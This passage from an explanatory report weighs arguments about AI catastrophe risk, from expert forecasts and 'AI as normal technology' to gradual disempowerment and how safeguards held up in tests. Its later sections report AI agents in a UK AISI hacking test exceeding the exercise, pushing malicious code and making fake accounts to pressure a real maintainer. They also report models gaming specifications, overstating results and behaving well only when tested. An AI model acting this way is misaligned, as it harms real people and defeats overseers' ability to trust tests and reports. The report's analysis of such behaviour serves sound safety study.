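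The spring estimates may already be out of date. LEAP's experts also forecast results on a test by METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The experts expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on 3.4-hour tasks by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a similar forecast from early in the year, that AI would reach 24-hour tasks at a 50% success rate by December. About a month later, a new model had reached roughly 12 hours.

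*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) provides another example. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 14 years before that date. The early proof does not refute the forecast, but it suggests that the experts' dates for harder achievements may also be too late.

### Estimates of catastrophe

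Forecasts of disaster vary even more than forecasts of AGI, partly because people are answering different questions. LEAP's survey, conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026, defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results for two cases, one in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

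| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100, if progress to 2030 is slow | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2030, if progress is rapid | 1% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | By 2050, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 62% |
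| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |

None of these figures is close to Hubinger's. He put the chance that everyone dies within a decade at more than 10%, while the median LEAP expert, even assuming rapid progress, gave a 10% chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2100. Of the same experts, 57.5% expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, so they are not generally pessimistic about it. Critics are therefore right that Hubinger's estimate is well above the middle of expert opinion, but a 2% to 10% chance of a disaster on that scale does not justify calling the danger imaginary.

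In late 2025, researchers questioned a different panel of 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that, if nobody acts over the next five years, the experts think 18 of the 24 risks each have a more than 10% chance of causing a "catastrophic" outcome. With realistic countermeasures, the number falls to five. "Catastrophic" outcomes included losses of more than $100 billion, a global collapse of democracy and more than a million deaths. That definition is closer to LEAP's smaller harm event, which its experts gave a 62% chance of happening by 2050, than to the death of a tenth of humanity.

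### How wording changes the answer

The best evidence on how question wording affects these forecasts comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The researchers asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and the combined forecast was an even chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the even-chance date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been close, but they were 69 years apart, and the researchers could not explain why.

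The answers also depended on the form of the question. Respondents asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% put human-level AI 17 years away. Those asked for the chance at fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, gave answers that implied 34 years. Neither form is obviously right.

The median estimate for extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Grace and colleagues asked one group how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 47% gave at least 10%. They asked a different group about the same outcome caused specifically by people failing to control AI, and 51% gave at least 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the more specific outcome should have seemed less likely. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign that respondents calculated their answers carefully.

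Forecasts can depend more on who answers than on how the question is worded. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a Harvard audience gave a median answer of about 50% before the talk. The question was adapted from one to which the researchers in 2023 gave 5%.

Even specialists can misread such numbers. According to *Introducing LEAP*, LEAP's organisers had to correct a report because a figure of 23% was a share of the panel, not a probability.

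### Why "more than 10%" is hard to score

A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on 1,000 days should see rain on about 100 of them. If the true chance were 0.1%, it would rain on about one, and the mistake would soon be obvious.

Hubinger's forecast covers a single decade, but ten years of survival would be only weak evidence against it, and nobody would be left to record an extinction. Suppose that someone thinks Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% are equally likely to be right. Humanity has a 90% chance of surviving until 2036 if Hubinger is right and a 99.9% chance if the sceptic is. If humanity does survive, the probability that Hubinger was right falls from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999), or about 47%.

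Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Hinton, who puts the probability of doom between 10% and 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess". The guesses range from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to LeCun's view that AI doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some wider disaster. Ball complains that Hubinger's number seems to come out of thin air. A probability can legitimately express a person's judgement without a long record of similar events, but then other people need to see the reasoning.

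Intermediate predictions offer a partial check. Someone who expects a takeover by 2036 should also expect certain things by 2028 or 2030, and those predictions can be scored. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find such questions. They collected 75 whose answers would substantially change the participants' views of the risk, and estimated how informative each answer would be about extinction by 2100. Marcus has also made a prediction that can be checked, in a bet against the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) lists ten tasks, including writing a Pulitzer-quality book and making a Nobel-quality discovery.

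So far such checks have not shown whose views about extinction to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with views about existential risk. Superforecasters were much less worried than AI experts and more surprised by AI's progress, but that pattern covers only a few questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) adds that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

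More facts about current AI may not bring optimists and pessimists about extinction closer to agreement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on a popular technology podcast, and found that the two groups rarely disagreed about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They differ on how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

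### From superintelligence to everyone's death

Marcus objects that nobody has carefully explained how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human even if people could not unplug it. This objection does not depend on when such a system might arrive. He thinks the best attempt at an explanation, Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is weak on this point. In his view, people who expect extinction know little about how wars work and underestimate humanity.

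Axios lists the usual scenarios, in which a rogue AI develops biological or chemical weapons, cripples infrastructure with a cyberattack, or gathers enough power to bring down civilisation. Each could kill a great many people, but none would obviously kill everyone, since epidemics miss isolated groups and some people would survive without electricity.

A better reply is that people can expect to lose to a more intelligent system without knowing what weapon it would use. A beginner at chess can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves, and anyone who could predict them would be a grandmaster too. Dafoe and Russell similarly see the danger in the unpredictable and perhaps irreversible effects of running a system more intelligent than the people who set its goals. An AI that had already won control could also kill everybody over decades instead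 of in one attack, or it could use the land, energy and food supply that people depend on.

This reply shows that the lack of a detailed plan is not evidence of safety, but it is weaker support for a numerical estimate. Chess has fixed rules and equal forces, and a grandmaster who starts without most of the pieces can lose to an ordinary player. An AI would have to act through factories, laboratories and people, at least at first. Hubinger's estimate also requires a takeover followed by the death of everyone, both within ten years. If the chance of a takeover were 20%, at least half of all takeovers would have to end in extinction within the decade to justify his figure. Marcus's objection applies to the step from takeover to extinction, and gives little reason to lower the estimated risk of a takeover or of a disaster that kills millions.

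### When work has to begin

Whether the alarm is premature in the other sense depends on how long a remedy takes as well as on when the danger arrives. Suppose a remedy takes ten years to develop and put into use.

| The danger arrives in | Work must begin |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 years ago |
| 15 years | Within 5 years |
| 40 years | Within 30 years |

If the danger is certain to be 40 years away, critics can reasonably say that other problems should come first. But nobody knows which of the table's three rows applies. If all three are equally likely, people who start preparing today will be ready in two cases out of three, and people who start in six years will be ready in only one. Waiting for experts to agree on a date could therefore use up the time needed to prepare.

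In the top row, starting today would not help unless people also shortened the work or postponed the danger. A five-year delay in AI development would be just enough. Amodei's call for slower progress rests on this reasoning, which applies to Coxon's date of 2030. If Hubinger's date of 2036 is right, a ten-year remedy would have to begin now.

LEAP's figures suggest less urgency. If AGI is the danger and has a roughly 20% chance of arriving by 2039, work on a ten-year remedy should begin by 2029 to have about an 80% chance of being ready in time. By the same reasoning, Ng lost nothing by leaving the problem alone in 2015, since even a danger arriving in 2030 would not have required work until 2020. But this calculation assumes that people know how long the remedy takes. If it takes 20 years, work on a danger arriving in 2030 should have begun in 2010.

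Ng's stronger point was that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. Early research can be wasted if the systems it studies turn out to be unlike the dangerous ones. The researchers in the 2023 survey had some sympathy with this view. Grace and colleagues showed them Russell's argument that an advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Fifty-four percent called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Even so, 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

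Dafoe and Russell give a historical reason for not waiting. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The case shows that experts may get very little warning of a breakthrough. A single case proves little more than that, and enthusiasts for controlled fusion have been waiting for decades.

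Sarma and colleagues propose that governments plan for AGI now, without settling when it will arrive, and agree in advance which observable events should make them reconsider. They compare AGI to a possible war over Taiwan, which governments prepare for even if they think it unlikely. One suggested trigger is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, which would mean revising any plan that assumes AGI is distant. Redwood Research's evidence suggests that AI can already often do this when the results are easy to check.

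## The argument that gradual development leaves time to correct mistakes

Agreeing on warning signs in advance, as Sarma and colleagues propose, only helps if people have time to respond. Many critics of the doom warnings argue that there will be plenty of time, because AI will become powerful in stages and people can notice and correct mistakes along the way.

### Checkpoints on the way to a takeover

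Swoboda and colleagues quote the shortest version of this argument from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can tamper with is "straightforward: don't build one".

Four AI researchers, including a vice president at Google, published a fuller version of this argument in 2023. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that one species can drive another to extinction by competing for its resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. They argue that AI cannot do any of these without human help, because people supply its electricity, chips and networks, decide whether to give it weapons, and build the data centres that determine its effect on the climate. AI could do without people only if machines ran everything from mining and shipping to chip factories and power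 stations. They expect robotics to advance much more slowly than software, so each major step towards such an economy would give people a chance to intervene.

Richards and colleagues also treat the checkpoints as warnings. If governments started building autonomous weapons of mass destruction, for example, people would know that the danger had become more realistic and deserved a higher priority. Richards and colleagues therefore don't have to prove that extinction by AI is impossible, and they support some research on the risk. They compare it to the risk of an asteroid strike, which could also wipe out humanity but is so unlikely that little money goes toward the threat.

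They point out that less intelligent species have wiped out more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, for example, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species. This is good evidence against the idea that intelligence alone decides which species survives, but it is less reassuring than they suggest, because it also means that one form of life can destroy others without hostility or a plan.

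Richards and colleagues also argue that a superintelligence would want to preserve humans because it would need them as much as humans need oxygen-producing plants. But people clear forests even though they depend on plants. An AI that needed workers to run its power stations would have a reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them in charge. Its dependence on people is therefore a better argument against extinction than against permanent loss of human control.

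### Before and after superintelligence

Swoboda and colleagues turn the argument into five checkpoints:

1. People decide whether to build a superintelligence.
2. People decide whether to give up control of the resources it needs.
3. People decide whether to automate the whole economy.
4. People decide whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
5. People shut it down if it becomes dangerous.

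They doubt that the last four would hold once a superintelligence existed, since by definition it would be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, break into military networks, and keep copies of itself in many places. It could also become so entangled with banks and power grids that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he was mainly worried about misuse.

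This objection depends on the order of events. People could decide whether to automate most of the economy or build autonomous weapons before anyone builds a superintelligence, while they still have the power to refuse. The last four checkpoints are much weaker if superintelligence comes first, which is more likely if software advances much faster than robotics, as Richards and colleagues expect.

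The 2023 pause letter and Amodei's proposal to pace development are both attempts to use the first checkpoint. Pinker and the people he criticises therefore agree that humans can choose not to build a dangerous AI, but disagree about whether humans will.

Swoboda and colleagues think this argument depends on two conditions, neither of which is guaranteed. Developers have to recognise when they are about to build something dangerous, but new abilities can appear unexpectedly, and the tools for examining a model's inner workings can give plausible but wrong explanations. Developers also have to cooperate, but no leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023.

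The advice "Don't build one" also works only if every developer follows it. Suppose ten companies and governments are able to build a dangerous superintelligence, and each has a 95% chance of deciding not to. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made the other leading version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they put it in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control.

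Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new habits, workplaces and laws. Invention can be very fast while the other three stay slow. Since most of AI's benefits and dangers come from its use, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society will have time to adapt.

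Electricity is their main historical example. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers around production lines. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime, to make decisions about them. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals that tried a more complex tool, built by the company Epic to predict sepsis, found that it missed two-thirds of cases. It had done well in testing partly because its data included whether a doctor had already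 prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misaligned AI. If someone sends a robot to get paperclips "as quickly as possible" and it steals them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone lets it run a factory. An AI has to perform well on small tasks before people trust it with large ones. One objection is that a deceptive AI could behave well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can tackle by examining a model's inner workings and using other AI systems to detect deception.

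They also reject the premise behind Swoboda and colleagues' doubts. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea, and predict that AI will not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If that is right, the later checkpoints are stronger than Swoboda and colleagues think. Researchers can test the prediction about persuasion on today's models, but they would have to ask people to give up something that matters to them, and ethics rules limit how much researchers can ask.

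AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the essay on six points, including slow diffusion and the "speed limits" on progress. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains the disagreement about speed with two examples. Waymo's self-driving cars took about 20 years to develop because each stage needed careful trials on real roads. The program AlphaZero took three hours to become better at chess than any human because it learned by playing against itself.

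An AI can learn some dangerous abilities, such as programming and hacking, the way it learns chess, by practising on a computer and finding out at once whether it has succeeded. It can't learn to drive or run a hospital that way. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow change is therefore stronger for hospitals and factories than for cyberattacks. Their essay also leaves out military AI, although autonomous weapons are among the most important checkpoints in Richards and colleagues' argument.

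### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. In it they said they had been wrong to think that AI adoption only felt faster than earlier changes because of a cognitive bias. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait for cheaper computers and better connections, and learned to use it gradually. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They still insist that having access to a feature is different from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

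The guide also separates the economic argument from the safety argument. The first depends on slow diffusion, while the second depends mainly on people being able to control AI even if it doesn't share their values. A reader can accept either without the other. In a footnote, the pair acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better successor. They do not expect self-improvement to produce a superintelligence, because many of the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the software.

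The journalist Derek Thompson accepted only the economic half of the argument. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asked whether AI was normal and concluded that its dangers were not. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They agreed that slow adoption gives no protection from misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without first reorganising a company. Safety from misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

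Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect the transition to be smooth by default. They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk of cyberattack, and that governments have invested too little in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They still oppose strict limits on releasing AI models, partly because freely available models are only months behind the best ones.

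This makes their case much less comforting than critics of doom warnings sometimes assume. Slow adoption is a reason to be calm about institutions handing decisions to AI, but not about attacks from outside. Hugging Face had not adopted the OpenAI agents that attacked it in 2026. If safety depends on defences that governments have neglected to fund, some alarm may help persuade them to pay.

### When checkpoints fail together

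Suppose there are five checkpoints, each with a 20% chance of failing, and a disaster happens only if all of them fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000.

Now suppose that some common cause has a 10% chance of making all five fail together. Each checkpoint still fails 20% of the time overall, so each has to fail about 11% of the time when the common cause is absent. The chance that all five fail is then

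0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111⁵ ≈ 0.1,

or about 10%. That is more than 300 times the earlier figure, although no single checkpoint has become less reliable. Adding more checkpoints hardly helps, as the last column shows.

| Chance of the common cause | Chance that all five checkpoints fail | Chance that all fail if there are ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.032% | 0.00001% |
| 1% | 1.03% | 1.00% |
| 10% | 10.00% | 10.00% |

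These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the calculation shows that the number of checkpoints is weak evidence of safety unless the critic also explains why the checkpoints would not fail for the same reason.

Commercial pressure could weaken several checkpoints at once. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the first company to automate AI research could gain a decisive advantage, which gives companies a strong incentive to take humans out of the process. A company seeking that advantage might shorten its tests, give its AI more access to computers, play down worrying results and lobby against a law that would delay it.

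Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies in industries from steamboats to aviation also raced to cut corners, and that regulation ended these races by making companies pay for their accidents. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has done better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. But they admit that social media went differently. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, whereas researchers still disagree about which of society's problems social media caused. Regulating after an accident also works only if the accident is survivable.

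A shared mistake could have the same effect. Swoboda and colleagues note that Hinton and LeCun disagree so much about the danger that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. If the developers, auditors and officials at successive checkpoints all learned from that group, they would probably miss the same warning signs. The AI itself could also cause several checks to fail. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could pass every one, and if developers use one AI to check another, both may have the same flaw.

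Faster development makes all of this worse because it leaves less time between checkpoints. Five checkpoints spread over ten years are two years apart, which gives a legislature some chance to react, but five spread over one year are about ten weeks apart.

Failures can also make later checkpoints safer. A frightening accident may lead companies to test more carefully and governments to pass laws. If each failure halved the chance of the next, the five probabilities would be 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, and all five checkpoints would fail only about once in three million cases. Critics who expect people to learn from mistakes rely on this effect. It works only if people notice each failure, understand its cause and have time to respond before the next checkpoint.

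### How much AI speeds up AI research

The time between checkpoints depends partly on how much AI accelerates its own development. Slow adoption is least likely to limit AI's effect in this area, because the companies that develop AI models can use them immediately.

AI laboratories evidently already use AI in their own research. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that the vast majority of people he met at leading laboratories and around Silicon Valley now programmed entirely through AI. He concluded that AI had automated a major component of AI research. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI's researchers use Sol throughout development, from fixing training systems to running experiments. Sol also carried out the later stages of a smaller model's training from fairly vague instructions.

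Anthropic said in June that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help, but that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". It also said that humans now made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of work. That figure is less dramatic if humans still make the important decisions, such as which problem to study. Both companies also have a commercial interest in praising these models, because they sell them.

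Independent tests have shown weaker results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models a problem that human researchers had recently solved with a new training method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the solution and had to invent something as good. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported in October that the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results. Two newer models came closer to matching the human method, but they already knew about it.

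Narayanan and Kapoor were part of a team that ran a more open-ended test, described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers for their research questions, then gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. Those researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent. When their own automated reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats.

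Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the project's leaders were already known as sceptics about rapid self-improvement, though they say they recruited some collaborators who did not share that view. But the results are consistent with another test at Epoch AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on the group's own work tasks.

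AI does much better when a computer can score the result. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image-recognition system to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on a single chip. Claude Fable 5 beat the previous best solution, but it was also the model most prone to satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

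How much AI speeds up research depends on the work it cannot do. Kirgis and colleagues cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Even if AI does part of the work 100 times faster, the time the rest takes limits the overall speedup.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as fast |
| 90% | 9 times as fast |
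| 99% | 50 times as fast |

In the first row, humans remain the bottleneck and progress is only moderately faster. This supports the critics as long as AI is poor at choosing research directions and recognising dead ends. But the table is also a reason not to rely on a steady pace, because going from 90% to 99% makes research more than five times faster. A fairly small improvement in AI's judgement could therefore greatly shorten the time between checkpoints.

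Nobody knows how close that is. Ho and Whitfill, who also write for Epoch AI, argue that the debate about explosive progress rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they recommend experiments to improve them. The October results suggest that AI could not yet replace human researchers, but it could speed up their work without replacing them, and Amodei says it already has.

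### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently even if AI improves step by step, no single advance transforms the world, and no AI is openly hostile. This challenges an assumption both sides have made so far, that slow change is safer than fast change.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how people would gradually lose control of their institutions to AI. Companies replace workers and then managers with AI, so people have less and less say in what the economy produces. AI creates more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. It also runs an efficient state in which citizens have no real part. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and people eventually lose the power to change them back.

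*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which AI takes over so many jobs that people cannot afford basic necessities. It presents this as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. That is a serious problem for the checkpoint argument, because people are less likely to intervene without an obvious moment to do so.

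Suppose that each year people hand AI 5% of the important decisions they still make. Each transfer is small and may save money or improve a service. After 14 years people make fewer than half of the decisions, and after 45 years fewer than a tenth. Voters who would have refused the whole change at once might accept every step.

Jedlička thinks this picture leaves out how societies behave. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, even though people organise, protest and change their minds. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people can decide whether to walk through. The new state laws on chatbots and the opposition to data centres give this reply some support. But Jedlička also expects that the mere anticipation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict.

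Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, job losses, concentrated power and the decline of democracy are more important than an AI takeover, though these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, because poorly controlled systems will make too many mistakes to make business sense.

Their own essay raises a problem for this view. They write that if a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, either the person tends to start approving decisions without checking them or the company loses to a less careful competitor. They therefore prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. These may work well against accidents, but competition could weaken them too, and a system that makes no obvious mistakes can still take decisions away from people.

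The two views may also be closer than they look. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting steady progress over the next few decades towards AI that can replace people in much of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that human labour will become unnecessary. But if AI does become that capable, slow adoption would not rule out gradual disempowerment and could be how it happens.

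Kulveit and colleagues do not consider this outcome inevitable. They call for international coordination, regulation that limits how fast AI gains influence, and better data on how much influence people are losing. Much of that work would begin with job loss, manipulative content and unaccountable government decisions, which critics of the doom warnings already want legislators to address.

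## How safeguards have performed in tests and incidents

Narayanan and Kapoor expect audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs to help keep AI under human control. That expectation is easier to check than most claims in this dispute, because companies and governments have tested many safeguards, and some failed in 2026.

### The layers of protection

Developers combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses.

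| Layer | How it works |
|---|---|
| Training | Developers reward a model for refusing dangerous requests and staying within its instructions |
| Filters on use | Separate programs check requests and answers and block dangerous ones |
| Monitoring | People and other AI systems watch what a model does, and can stop it or investigate later |
| Tests before release | Company staff and outside testers look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour |
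| Company thresholds | A company decides in advance which abilities call for stronger protection |
| Law | Governments require companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo audits |

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, combines some of these layers of safeguards. In tests that try to trick a model into helping with forbidden hacking, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also makes the model refuse more kinds of request from accounts it considers high-risk, and widens its monitoring of them.

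The share of forbidden requests that got through fell from 41% with Sol to 8.5% with Astra. This supports the critics, because Astra's help would have to be nearly five times as damaging as Sol's to cancel out the improvement. But someone who makes ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Account monitoring therefore matters, because it may catch a person who keeps trying.

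OpenAI's thresholds for hacking ability are called "High" and "Critical". A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra was the first to reach Critical.

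OpenAI released Astra anyway, with stronger safeguards. Critics can fairly say the threshold worked, because the company measured a dangerous ability and responded to it. But Astra still has that ability, so its safety depends on the other layers of protection.

Law is the newest layer of protection against catastrophes. The state laws on frontier models mainly require companies to disclose information, which does more to help people learn from a failure than to prevent one.

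### Novices in a biology laboratory

Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from biology. Leading language models have outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, and many researchers worry that the models could help an amateur produce a biological weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested how much practical help the models give in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

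Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without the models. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

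So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

The companies' safety filters were off during the trial, so it did not test how well they work. It does strengthen the critics' point about ability, since even unfiltered models gave novices no large advantage. The result is a reason to be calm about amateurs using the models of mid-2025, but a much weaker reason to be calm about the models of December 2026 or what a trained biologist could do with them.

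### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AI agents taking a hacking test had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It had run the same challenge 122 times with several models, and an agent did this in ten of those runs.

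Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, leaving one such run among the other 79. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

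AISI had deliberately removed several layers of safeguards. To measure hacking ability, it had given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters, and it accepted that these choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, notes that neither model was on sale in the configuration AISI used. Because the layers were removed together, none could make up for the loss of another, which is a small example of checkpoints failing for a common reason.

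However, the models' training was still in place and did not stop them. AISI (2026) replayed the situation in simulation and found that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Mythos 5 frequently concluded in its reasoning that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. Models from other companies produced similar results, though Mythos 5 was the most extreme.

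Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, though a critic might object that a model taking a test has no reason to treat anyone as real. The July incident supports their recommendation because the people in it were real.

AISI's next steps were closer to what the critics expect. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened control of internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that most testing could resume. People had noticed the failure before it did harm and repaired the weaknesses that allowed it, although the last safeguard was a maintainer outside the institute.

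### Anthropic's own incidents

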